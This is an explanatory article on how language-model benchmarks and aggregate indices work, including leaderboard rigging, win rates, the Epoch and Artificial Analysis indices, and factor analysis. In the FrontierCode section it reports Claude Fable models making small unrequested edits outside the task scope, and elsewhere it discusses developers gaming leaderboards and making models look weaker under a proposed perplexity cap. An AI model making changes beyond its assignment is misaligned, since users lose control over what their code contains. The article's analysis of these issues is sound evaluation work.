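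Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models, used the harness for its Open LLM Leaderboard. The leaderboard opened in 2023 with four tests: ARC, HellaSwag, MMLU and TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Hugging Face ran the tests on models people submitted and ranked the models by average score. A small developer could therefore compare a new model with hundreds of others without rerunning them all. A common procedure matters because different code for the same test can change the ranking of models, as Hugging Face found with MMLU.

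Shared software cannot help when outsiders have no access to a model. Google never released PaLM, so the developers of Meta's first Llama model could not rerun the tests on it and had to copy PaLM's scores from Google's report. Biderman and colleagues point out that running a large suite through a commercial service is also expensive, especially for independent researchers, whose results would be the most credible. They think the field has come to accept that developers "grade their own homework".

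### Harder exams

Hendrycks and colleagues hoped that MMLU would be an "enduring and informative goalpost". By 2024 the best models scored close to 90%, about what the researchers had estimated for human experts. MMLU had remained challenging for about four years, much longer than GLUE had.

MMLU-Pro, released in 2024, kept the exam format but made it harder. It has about 12,000 questions with up to ten options each, so guessing scores about 10% instead of 25%. It dropped questions that were easy for models and added new ones that need more reasoning. Models are given five worked examples and write out their reasoning. The best model at the time scored about 73%.

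GPQA, from 2023, is much smaller and admits questions by a stricter rule. People who had or were working towards doctorates in biology, physics and chemistry wrote 448 questions that other experts in the field should be able to answer and clever outsiders should not, even with a search engine. Experts scored 65% and outsiders 34%, despite the outsiders spending more than half an hour on a typical question. GPT-4 scored 39%. Developers usually report results on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that most clearly met the rule. Because this selection leaves so few questions, Diamond scores are much less precise than scores on MMLU, which has 14,079.

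Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), from 2025, has 2,500 questions, some of which include images, across dozens of subjects. Specialists from many countries contributed the questions, and the organisers kept only those that leading models had failed. The first scores were below 10%, but the selection rule would have produced a low score in any case, so they are weak evidence of how far HLE was beyond the models' abilities. The later rise in scores is more informative, since the organisers could not choose questions to defeat models that did not yet exist.

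### Which tests still separate the leading models

In mid-2026 the best models' scores on GPQA Diamond were too close together to rank them. In Anthropic's results, which the website CodingFleet reproduced, Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored between 91.3% and 94.5%. For a model with a true accuracy of 94%, the standard error on the benchmark's 198 questions is about 1.7 points, so chance could account for the order. On HLE the same four models had scores spread over more than 15 points.

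Agent tests have also become outdated. Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, trains its own coding models, including SWE-2. Its *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) compares seven models on two versions of Terminal-Bench, in which an agent completes tasks on a command line. Cognition also makes FrontierCode, a benchmark of changes to real software, and its *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) compares eight models on the old and new versions.

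| Test | Models compared | Lowest score | Highest score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 4 | 91.3 | 94.5 | 3.2 |
| HLE, without tools | the same 4 | 41.4 | 56.8 | 15.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 7 | 81.5 | 92.8 | 11.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | the same 7 | 7.6 | 57.9 | 50.3 |
| FrontierCode 1.1 | 8 | 43.9 | 54.6 | 10.7 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | the same 8 | 17.7 | 45.5 | 27.8 |

The Terminal-Bench results show that models with similar scores on a saturated test can perform very differently on its replacement. SWE-2 came first on version 2.1 with 92.8%, just ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 (91.4%) and GPT-6 Astra (89.9%). On version 4 it scored 27.3%, about half as much as Fable 5.1 (55.8%) and Astra (57.9%). Version 4 leans towards scientific and engineering problems, such as computational biology and physics simulation, so SWE-2 may have lacked specialist knowledge more than command-line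 skill.

A test can also stop separating models well before their scores approach 100%. All eight models scored around 50% on FrontierCode 1.1. The subset Cognition used for these scores has only 100 tasks, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, and a score near 50% on 100 tasks can have a standard error of up to 5 percentage points. Most of the differences between neighbouring models were therefore too small to tell us much about which model was better.

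### What a developer reported in September 2026

Companies often release a new model with a system card, a long document about how they tested the model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (1 September 2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which have the same weights but different levels of safeguards. Mythos has the weaker safeguards, and only vetted customers can use it.

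The section on capabilities covers more than 30 tests. The first seven test work on software or a command line, followed by tests of research-level physics and mathematics, web search, reading charts, operating a computer, office and legal work, medicine and the life sciences. Neither MMLU-Pro nor GPQA has a heading, and MMLU appears only in a multilingual version, GMMLU, near the end. HLE is the only broad academic exam in the summary table.

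| Test | What the model does | Items | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE, without tools | Answers expert questions | 2,500 | 60.9 | 57.8 | – |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Does technical work on a command line | 66 | 55.8 | 42.0 | 37.3 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | Carries out steps of scientific research | 70 | 52.6 | 24.7 | 22.4 |
| FrontierSWE v2 | Completes very long engineering projects | 34 | 57 | 48 | 32 |
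| OSWorld 2.0, every step correct | Operates a desktop with mouse and keyboard | 108 | 41.7 | 36.1 | – |

Most of these tests have far fewer items than MMLU, but each item is much longer. On FrontierSWE v2, the strongest models often work for close to 20 hours on one task, such as translating a large physics program into another programming language. Anthropic ran each Terminal-Bench-Science task ten times for Fable 5.1, and the standard error was still 3.5 to 4.5 points. Repetition helped little because a given model solved about two-thirds of the tasks either almost every time or almost never, so a much more precise score would require more tasks. Fable 5.1's lead over Fable 5 is too large for this uncertainty to explain, but a lead of 4 or 5 points could be due to chance.

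HELM's principle of testing every model in the same way has mostly been abandoned. Anthropic took most of its competitors' scores from their own publications or from public leaderboards, and its summary table has no GPT-5.6 Sol score for several tests, including HLE. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, GPT-5.6 Sol ran in OpenAI's agent program and the Claude models ran in Anthropic's. A good argument for this is that customers are likely to use each model with its developer's program, but the scores then reflect the combination of model and program rather than the model alone.

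Tools and safeguards also change the scores. On Chartography, a test of reading specialised charts, Fable 5.1 scored 42.6% when it could only look at the image and 86.2% when it could also crop the image and write code to analyse it. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, although their weights are identical. If this difference is more than chance, it reflects Fable's stronger safeguards. A customer would want Fable's score, but someone assessing how dangerous the underlying model could be would need Mythos's.

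The summary table gives a separate result for each test instead of an average, and the tests mostly consist of particular kinds of work. This is easier to interpret than a single number for general ability, but it leaves the developer a lot of freedom to choose which kinds to include. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports that when Anthropic released the models in November, one of the two led on 13 of the 15 lines in its comparison. Several of those lines had no score for Google's newest model, Gemini 4 Carbon.

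### FrontierCode and the return of defined tasks

FrontierCode tests a single job. An agent receives a copy of an open-source project and a description of a problem, and must produce a change that the project's maintainers, who decide which contributions to accept, would merge into the official code. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) argued in *Introducing FrontierCode* that earlier benchmarks had shown that models could write correct code, and that the open question was whether they could write good code.

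The first version, from June 2026, had 150 tasks. More than 20 maintainers wrote the tasks, based them on their own projects, and spent over 40 hours on each. They also wrote the grading criteria, which cover whether the change works, whether it breaks anything else, and whether it follows the project's conventions. Hidden tests check some of the criteria, and a language model checks others. Some criteria are blocking, so a change that fails any one scores zero. Otherwise the score is a weighted combination of the criteria. An average of 45% could come from a model that scores zero on half of the tasks and does very well on the others, or from one that rarely scores zero but often writes mediocre code.

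For version 2.0, released in October, Cognition used more projects and larger tasks. The model solutions change 67% more files than those in version 1.1, and each task has more blocking criteria. Cognition also put more weight on thoroughness, which means meeting requirements that the instructions do not state but a good programmer would infer. For example, if the instructions mention a bug in one part of the code and the same bug exists in a similar part, the agent should fix both. Cognition contrasts this with a Terminal-Bench 4.0 task whose instructions list the required features, the optional features, and the exact speed the program must reach.

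The harder version separated the models much more clearly. GPT-6 Astra was 5.7 points ahead of Grok 4.7 on version 1.1 and 14.2 points ahead on version 2.0. Cognition has an interest in the results because it competes with the companies whose models it tests, but its own model, SWE-2, fell from third place to sixth among the eight models after the revision. In November Fable 5.2 took the lead with 49.1%, ahead of Astra at 42.8% and Gemini 4 Carbon at 41.1%. Franzen points out that Fable ran at a very high effort setting, which lets a model reason for longer, and Carbon at a medium one, so the 8-point gap may overstate how much better Fable is.

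More effort can lower a model's score on FrontierCode. At its maximum effort setting, Fable 5.2 cost an average of $44.70 per task and scored lower than at the next setting down. Anthropic had found a similar pattern in Fable 5.1 on version 1.1, where the score peaked at medium effort. According to Anthropic's September system card, this happened because the model solved more tasks correctly with more effort but also made more small changes that nobody had asked for, such as adding a comment in a neighbouring file. FrontierCode counts any edit outside the scope of the task as a failure, even a helpful one.

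The result depends on a convention as well as on skill, as did ChatGPT's score for finding names in CoNLL-2003. But a coding agent can read the whole project before it changes anything. It makes sense to test whether the agent can work out local conventions from the existing code, since that is part of a programmer's job. However, some maintainers might accept a change despite one extra comment.

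FrontierCode is in some ways closer to SQuAD than to MMLU, since it and SQuAD each define one task and score how well a system does it. Unlike SQuAD, FrontierCode has no training set, and its entrants are mostly general models. A good score is still fairly direct evidence that a model can often make acceptable changes to projects like those in the benchmark. Treating a good MMLU score as evidence of usefulness at work requires assuming that a model that answers exam questions about a subject can also apply that knowledge.

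The strict standard also makes the scores hard to compare with human work. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the change the project originally accepted, partly because Cognition's reviewers often found subtle faults in the originals. Some changes that maintainers merged might therefore fail the test. A score of 49.1% leaves plenty of room for improvement, but it does not mean that a maintainer would reject half of the model's work.

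## How many scores become one number

Anthropic's September table gave a separate result for each test, but someone comparing dozens of models usually wants a single figure. An aggregate score is one number computed from a model's results on several benchmarks. Different methods of computing it can rank the same models in different orders.

### Means and win rates

GLUE and SuperGLUE used the plain mean, so a point on one test counted as much as a point on any other. Tests on which models' scores are far apart therefore affect the ranking more than tests on which they are close. A mean also needs scores on a common scale, which HELM did not have because its scenarios used different metrics.

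For this reason HELM first ranked models by mean win rate, as Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, explain. On a single test, a model's win rate is the share of the other models that it beats. With *m* tests and *n* models, the mean win rate of model *A* is

W(*A*) = (1/*m*) Σ (number of models that *A* beats on the test) / (*n* − 1),

where the sum runs over the tests. An invented example shows how the two methods can disagree.

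| Model | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Mean | Mean win rate, X and Y only | Mean win rate, all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 90 | 50 | 50 | 63.3 | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| Y | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60.0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Z | 75 | 40 | 40 | 51.7 | – | 0.44 |
| W | 74 | 39 | 39 | 50.7 | – | 0.11 |

X has the higher mean because of its 30-point lead on test 1, but Y wins two tests of three and so has the higher win rate when the two are alone. Then Z and W join the leaderboard. Both are worse than X on every test, but they beat Y on test 1, where Y now comes last of four. On tests 2 and 3, X is still second but now has two models below it. X's win rate rises to 0.78 and Y's stays at 0.67, so two weaker models have reversed the order although no score of X or Y has changed. (Gordienko and colleagues also count each model as matching itself. That gives 0.83 and 0.75, in the same order.)

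Both orders are valid. A buyer whose work is spread evenly over the three kinds of task, and who gains equally from every extra correct answer, should follow the mean and choose X. If a point on test 1 is worth much less than a point on the others, Y may be the better choice. The win rate doesn't require comparing points across tests, but it ignores the size of every lead, so Z gets as much credit for beating W by one point as X gets for beating Y by 30.

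In 2025 a newer suite from the same project, HELM Capabilities, went back to the mean score. Gordienko and colleagues report that it did so because win rates depended on which other models were on the leaderboard and could shift with small changes in a score.

### Tests as voters

The reversal in the example is familiar from social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. Each test can be treated as a ballot that ranks the models, and the leaderboard as the election result. When there are no ties, ranking by mean win rate gives the same order as the Borda count, an 18th-century voting rule that gives a candidate one point for every rival below it on each ballot. X gets 3 + 2 + 2 = 7 points and Y gets 0 + 3 + 3 = 6.

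The Borda count lacks a property called independence of irrelevant alternatives, under which the order of two candidates depends only on how voters rank those two. Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more candidates, any method of combining rankings that always has this property and a few other reasonable ones must let a single voter decide everything. The mean avoids Arrow's result because it uses scores as well as rankings, and Z and W cannot change the order of X and Y. But using the mean requires assuming that points on different tests are comparable.

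Pairwise majority does have the independence property. It ranks one model above another if the first does better on more than half of the tests. In the example, Y beats every other model on two of the three tests, so Y wins however many weak models join. But majorities can form a circle, with A ahead of B, B ahead of C and C ahead of A, and then there is no overall winner. Gordienko and colleagues found a clear majority winner in both suites they examined, so the problem may be rare at the top of real leaderboards.

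### How many tests a cheat would need

Gordienko and colleagues mainly studied how easily a developer could rig each kind of leaderboard by training a model on the test items. They assumed that such training gives a perfect score on the chosen tests and leaves all other scores unchanged. They then computed the smallest number of tests a developer would have to train on to rank a given model first.

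Suppose W's developer in the invented example cheats by training on the tests. Training on test 2 is enough to put W first by mean score, because a perfect score there raises W's mean from 50.7 to 71. But the same perfect score would leave W's mean win rate at 0.44, behind X's 0.67, so the developer would have to train on two tests to win by that measure.

The researchers applied this method to 22 models on HELM's version of MMLU and to 4,507 models on BIG-Bench Hard, a selection of difficult BIG-bench tasks that Hugging Face used on its leaderboard. These are the numbers of tests that a typical (median) model would need:

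| Rule | MMLU, out of 57 subjects | BIG-Bench Hard, out of 24 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 16 | 13 |
| Median | 23 | 12 |
| Pairwise majority | 29 | 12 |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 | 22 |

The mean score is easy to rig because large gains on a few tests can make up for low scores on all the others. Under the mean win rate, a perfect score on one test at most puts the model ahead of every other model on that test.

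A typical model starts well behind the leader, though, and the developers with the strongest motive to cheat are probably those just below first place. On MMLU, training on at most five subjects would put three of the 22 models (14%) first under the mean and one (5%) under the mean win rate. Both counts include the leader, which needs no training, so two challengers could win under the mean and none under the mean win rate.

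Gordienko and colleagues also proved that, under the mean win rate, finding the set of tests that takes the least effort to cheat on is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly. This offers little protection in practice, because standard software solved the problem exactly for suites of this size.

Their measure also doesn't account for developers who rig a model's win rate by submitting other models. In the example, X's developer could have put X ahead of Y by submitting Z and W, without training on any test. Even without rigging, leaderboards with open submissions attract many related models. The 4,507 models on BIG-Bench Hard came from only 718 accounts. A leaderboard that uses win rates should limit how many models each developer can enter, or count only each developer's best model.

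### Ratings from paired votes

Arena, a website that opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, ranks models by people's votes. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site then reveals which models they were.

The Bradley–Terry model turns votes like these into ratings. It gives each model *i* a strength θᵢ and assumes that

P(*i* beats *j*) = σ(θᵢ − θⱼ), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*x*)).

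The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and equal strengths give 1/2. A program searches for the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. Leaderboards usually convert the result to the Elo scale from chess, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds.

If model A wins 640 of 1,000 votes against B, its odds are 640 to 360, which is a lead of 100 points with a standard error of about 11. If B has the same lead over C, then A leads C by 200 points and should win 76% of votes against it, even if no visitor has compared the two. A site can therefore rank many models without collecting votes on every pair. But the method assumes that strengths lie on a single line, so it cannot represent a model that suits different prompts and therefore beats A but loses to C.

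An Arena rating measures which answers visitors prefer on the prompts they happen to type. It captures qualities that a test with fixed answers cannot, such as whether an explanation is pleasant to read. But visitors who don't know the answer to their own question may well vote for a wrong answer that sounds confident.

Developers can also influence the ratings by choosing what to publish. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh and colleagues showed that selective reporting of commercial models' results had distorted comparisons on the site. They found that Meta had tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4.

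Choosing the best of many versions raises a rating even if the versions are equally good. If 27 equal versions each get a rating with a standard error of 10 points, the highest rating will on average be about 20 points above the version's true strength. More votes reduce this error, and new votes after the release would correct it. More votes cannot correct a second problem, which arose when Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025. Llama 4 Maverick beat GPT-4o on the site, but visitors had voted on a different version from the one the public could use. Arena changed its policies afterwards.

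### Item response models and the Epoch index

Means and win rates work best when every model has taken every test. In practice developers stop running old tests once their models have mastered them, and nobody goes back to run old models on new ones. Item response theory, which test designers developed for exams and questionnaires, can handle such gaps. Columbia Public Health's *Item Response Theory* describes its simplest form, which has one number for a person's ability and one for the difficulty of a question. A common extension adds a slope:

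P(correct) = σ(*a*(θ − *b*)),

where θ is the ability, *b* the difficulty and *a* how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. This is close to the Bradley–Terry formula, with the question in the place of the opponent. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI, covers the two together.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, adapted the formula to whole benchmarks. Their method is the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index, published by the research organisation Epoch AI. The predicted score of model *m* on benchmark *b* is

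score(*m*, *b*) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b)),

where C_m is the model's capability, D_b the benchmark's difficulty and α_b its slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%.

In an invented example, two benchmarks both have a slope of 2, but the easy one has difficulty 1 and the hard one has difficulty 3. A model with capability 2 should score 88% on the easy benchmark and 12% on the hard one. A model with capability 3 should score 98% and 50%. The same improvement in capability adds 10 points on the easy benchmark and 38 on the hard one, so a plain mean would depend heavily on how many hard benchmarks it included. If a third model has taken only the hard benchmark and scored 27%, its capability must be about 2.5, which places it between the other two even though it has no score on the easy benchmark.

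The slope depends on how much the questions vary in difficulty. *A benchmark is a sensor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains this with a test of 1,000 questions. If all of them are about equally hard, the test is very good at separating models near that level and useless elsewhere. If their difficulty varies widely, the test works over a wider range but has few questions at any one level, so its results are noisier.

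Ho and colleagues estimated all three quantities from the benchmark scores. A program started with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusted them all to minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty for extreme values. The data had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, less than a fifth of the 6,802 scores in a complete table.

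Many solutions fit equally well, because predictions stay the same if you add the same amount to every capability and difficulty, or if you double them all and halve the slopes. The researchers settled on one solution by giving one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. For the public index, Epoch AI rescaled the capabilities so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 and GPT-5 has 150. Only differences between values are meaningful, so a value of 160 does not mean a model is twice as capable as one at 80.

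The method assumes that a single number can describe a model's capability, "which is of course not the case", as Ho and colleagues write. They made this assumption for simplicity and then checked the results. The predictions explained 81% of the variation on average for benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71% for those with more than 25.

Capabilities also tracked an outside measure, the length of tasks that models can complete, based on how long the tasks take people. A linear fit from capability to the logarithm of that time explained 85% of the variation, compared with a median of 62% for individual benchmarks. This is good evidence that combining tests gives a more informative number than picking one, but it does not settle whether a single general ability produces the pattern.

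Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on the software test SWE-bench Verified than its capability predicted, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on the image-based test GeoBench. Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. Ho and colleagues took this as weak evidence that Anthropic and Google had optimised for different things.

Difficulty estimates are least reliable for the newest benchmarks, because most models score close to zero on them and a score near zero fits a wide range of difficulties. Ho and colleagues thought their method probably overestimated how hard these benchmarks were.

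### What the Epoch index shows in late 2026

On 11 November, *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174. The previous leader, GPT-6 Astra, had a value of 166, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 162 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*).

Small gaps on the index mean little. In Epoch AI's table of record holders, GPT-5.5 Pro scores 161.7, with a range of 159.0 to 164.9, and Claude Fable 5 scores 162.5, with a range that starts at 159.3. If the later estimates are about as uncertain, Astra's two-point lead over Fable 5.1 could easily be noise, while Fable 5.2's eight-point lead over Astra is much harder to explain that way. When Epoch launched the index, a five-point gain corresponded to roughly double the task length. If that relationship still holds, an eight-point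 gain would mean tasks about three times as long.

Epoch also computes the index using only the tests in a single field. Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics, but its 164 in software engineering was below Fable 5.1's 167. Someone choosing between the two for coding by the overall index would have picked Astra, despite its lower software score. Epoch warns that a highly specialised model can have a low index and still be very good in its own field.

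A model's value can also change without a new test of that model, because Epoch fits each new result together with all the other data. Epoch requires at least four benchmark results per model and adds its own tests to those that developers report, since developers may publish only their good results. Its method can't correct for training aimed at particular benchmarks, so it overestimates some models. Epoch thinks this may be more common among models with openly available weights. If so, those models are further behind the commercial ones than the index indicates.

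### The Artificial Analysis index

The Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, is a weighted mean of test scores. The company runs all the tests itself with zero-shot instructions, so it has no missing scores to fill in. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 5.0.1 of the index has nine tests in four categories, and each category counts for a quarter of the total.

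| Category | Test | What the model does | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase v1.1 | Completes tasks from long business projects | 15% |
| | AutomationBench-AA | Carries out workflows across business software | 5% |
| | GDP.pdf | Answers questions about long professional documents | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes open-source projects | 15% |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Does technical work on a command line | 10% |
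| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | Does scientific work on a command line | 15% |
| | CritPt v2, hard subset | Solves research problems in physics | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Recalls facts (10%) without making them up (5%) | 15% |
| | HLE-Diamond | Answers expert questions | 10% |

Agent tests make up 60% of the weight. Ten extra points on FrontierCode raise the index by 1.5, while ten on GDP.pdf raise it by 0.5. The coding and science categories also overlap: most of the science score comes from work on a command line, so a model that uses the command line poorly loses points in both.

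Some weights sit in the scoring rules. AA-Briefcase produces an Elo rating, partly from language models that compare pairs of submissions, and a rating has no natural maximum. Artificial Analysis converts it to a share of the available points with

share = (Elo − 500) / 2,000,

and cuts off anything below 0 or above 1. It set the scale so that GPT-5.5 at medium effort has a rating of 1,000, which is a share of 0.25. A gain of 200 rating points adds 0.1 to the share, or 1.5 points to the index. If the company had divided by 1,000 instead, the same gain would add 3 points and AA-Briefcase would have twice the influence on the order of the models, with the same 15% in the table.

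The total can hide large differences between a model's scores. According to the machine learning writer Sebastian Raschka, Mistral Large 4 has an index of 26.0, with 40.6 in knowledge work, 31.7 in the general category, 18.9 in coding and 13.0 in science. A company that wants help with business documents would learn more from the knowledge work score than from the index.

Artificial Analysis replaces tests as models master them, which makes totals from different months hard to compare. On 1 September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Fable 5.1 a score of 65 at its second-highest effort setting. Improvado, a marketing-data company, later listed Fable 5.1 at 53, tied with GPT-6 Astra. The dates suggest that a new version of the index came out in between. *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops AI Index as MMLU Loses Relevance* (Voss, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 led in November with 65. A reader who compared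 the two 65s would wrongly conclude that Anthropic's models had not improved since September.

An index score may combine answers from more than one model. Claude Fable 5 passed some requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, as a safeguard. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that this happened on roughly 8% of the tasks in the Intelligence Index, most of them science questions, and that Artificial Analysis included the older model's answers in the score. Customers would get the same mixture, so the score is fair to them, but it is a poor estimate of what Fable 5 could do alone.

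In Improvado's comparison of Fable 5.1 and Astra, the ranking depended on the choice of aggregate. The two models tied on the Artificial Analysis index, Fable 5.1 came first on an Arena leaderboard for agents with overlapping error bars, and Astra scored higher on the Epoch index. When three reasonable methods disagree, the models are probably close enough that buyers should decide by price or by a test on their own work.

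### The mixture of questions

Every overall score also depends on which questions its tests contain. Even a single benchmark's score is a mean over subjects, weighted by the number of questions on each. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) introduces BenchHub, a collection of 839,000 items from 54 benchmarks, each labelled by subject and skill by a language model. The subject labels matched the checked labels for 87% of items, and the skill labels matched for 97%.

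The collection shows that tests with similar aims cover quite different subjects. Humanities and social science make up more than half of MMLU but only 25.5% of the prompts in Chatbot Arena. KMMLU, a Korean counterpart to MMLU, is 76.1% science, technology, engineering and mathematics. If a model scores lower on KMMLU than on MMLU, the reason could be the mix of subjects as much as the language.

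To measure the effect, BenchHub tested 15 open-weight models on sets of 1,000 questions drawn in four ways: at random, evenly across subjects, and in the proportions of two existing test collections, MixEval and Chatbot Arena. It repeated each draw 100 times. A model's average accuracy in English varied by 3.4 percentage points across the four mixtures, and by 5 points in the most extreme case. That is enough to reorder models with similar scores, although the broad ranking could stay the same.

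Larger differences appeared between single subjects. Between the science ranking and the art and sports ranking, 29.5% of the pairs of models changed order. Models with nearly the same total could also have different strengths. Among pairs within 5 points of each other overall, the median difference was 1.24 points in total accuracy but 4.70 points in a typical subject.

BenchHub also lets users set the mixture. For an imagined English legal chatbot, the researchers selected law questions that required reasoning and a written answer. Qwen3-30B did best on this selection, although it had come second to the larger Qwen3-Next-80B on an even mixture of subjects. For a guide to traditional Korean art, the top two models stayed the same and the order changed below them. A custom mixture can improve a shortlist with little effort, but it can only draw on existing questions.

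### Overall capability in law

Under the European Union's AI Act, a developer's legal duties depend partly on a judgement of its model's overall capability. Article 51 classifies a general-purpose model as having "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Developers of such models have extra duties, including testing them for dangerous behaviour and reporting serious incidents.

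The article requires evaluators to assess these capabilities with suitable technical tools, "including indicators and benchmarks", but it does not specify a benchmark or a passing score. A model is presumed to have these capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The European Commission can also designate a model below this threshold, using criteria in an annex to the Act. One criterion is how many tasks the model can do without additional training, which is close to what zero-shot evaluation measures.

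Computation is a crude substitute for capability, since better methods can produce a more capable model with the same computation. But a developer can calculate it before training begins, and it does not change when a new test or competitor is added. An index like Epoch's would be closer to what the Act is concerned with. Like an index, the Act's definition is relative to the best models, but the legal duties of a company near the threshold could change because Epoch had refitted its data. Indices are more useful to the Commission for noticing models that the computation rule has missed.

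### Perplexity as a limit

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a much simpler measure, perplexity, an idea from its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead the company, suggested that AI laboratories use it to set limits on how far models may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. The Next Web reported the proposal in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

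For a text of *N* tokens, perplexity is

exp(−(1/*N*) Σ log P(token | preceding text)).

If a model gives every actual next token a probability of 1/4, its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Perplexity needs no graders, answer formats or weights for different tests, and it can distinguish models even when they all score 100% on benchmarks. To compare models this way, laboratories would still have to agree on a secret or newly written text, and on a common unit such as the byte, because models split text into tokens differently.

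Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's figures on the measure and offered to collaborate on the problem, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Kaplan also warned that limiting perplexity would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for solving problems.

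These objections are strong because the proposal would use perplexity as a ceiling. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at mathematics or at using tools without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A laboratory that had reached the ceiling could therefore keep making its model more capable while its perplexity stayed the same. Perplexity is more informative when developers prepare their models in the same way, but competing laboratories prepare theirs differently.

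A limit would also give developers a reason to make their models look weaker than they are, whereas on a leaderboard they want them to look stronger. Making a model look weaker is easier, because a small change to its output probabilities can raise its perplexity without changing its most probable answers. Inspectors would need access to the model before such changes, and tests of what it can do.

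## Whether benchmark scores reflect one general ability

A single value such as the Epoch index can predict scores on many benchmarks because models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. Psychologists have long seen this pattern in people. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, traces this finding to 1904, when Charles Spearman observed that people's scores on very different mental tests were positively correlated. Spearman proposed that one hidden quantity, *g* or general intelligence, affected performance on all of them.

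Researchers now study language models with factor analysis, the method that grew out of this work. *AI Cartography* (2026) describes two extreme results that such an analysis could produce. If every benchmark measures a separate ability, an index of their scores is an average of unrelated quantities. If all benchmarks measure the same thing, one good benchmark could replace the index.

### How factor analysis works

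Suppose a model has taken *p* tests. Factor analysis assumes that its scores come from a smaller number *k* of hidden quantities, called latent factors:

*x* = *Lf* + *e*.

Here *x* lists the *p* scores and *f* lists the model's values on the *k* factors. *L* is a table of loadings, which show how strongly each factor affects each test. *e* contains whatever is specific to one test, including chance. Researchers observe only *x* and estimate the loadings from the correlations between tests across many models.

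With a single factor, and with all scores rescaled to the same spread, the correlation between tests *i* and *j* should be

*r*ᵢⱼ = *L*ᵢ*L*ⱼ.

Two tests with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 should therefore correlate at 0.72. The square of a test's loading is the share of its variance that the factor accounts for, which is 81% for the first test and 64% for the second.

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) reports the correlations between HELM's tasks across 29 models. This table shows four of those tasks, two in mathematics followed by two that test reading and common sense.

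| | GSM8K | MATH | NaturalQuestions | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1 | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| MATH | 0.96 | 1 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| NaturalQuestions | 0.67 | 0.72 | 1 | 0.91 |
| HellaSwag | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.91 | 1 |

A single factor cannot produce these correlations. If it did, the GSM8K–MATH correlation times the NaturalQuestions–HellaSwag correlation would equal the GSM8K–NaturalQuestions correlation times the MATH–HellaSwag correlation, because both would be the product of all four benchmarks' loadings. The first product is 0.87 and the second is 0.38.

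Two factors fit the correlations much better. If one factor affects only the two mathematics tests, with loadings of 0.98, the other affects only the remaining two tests, with loadings of 0.95, and the factors correlate at 0.65, then the predicted correlations are 0.96 between the mathematics tests, 0.90 between the other two, and 0.61 across the pairs. The actual correlations across the pairs range from 0.50 to 0.72.

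Many studies use a related method, principal component analysis. It finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures the most of what remains. The method has no error term, so the quirks of a single test's wording or answer format end up in the components, as Kearns points out in a master's thesis at Oxford. In the table above, the first component captures 79% of the variation and the second 18%. Four tests that a single factor cannot explain can therefore produce a first component of about 80%, which sounds like strong evidence for one ability.

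### One factor or several

Burnell and colleagues analysed 27 HELM tasks and found an average correlation of 0.56 between them. They used a procedure that balances fit against simplicity to choose three factors, which together accounted for 82% of the variance. They named the factors comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (how well a model predicts text), based on the tasks with the highest loadings.

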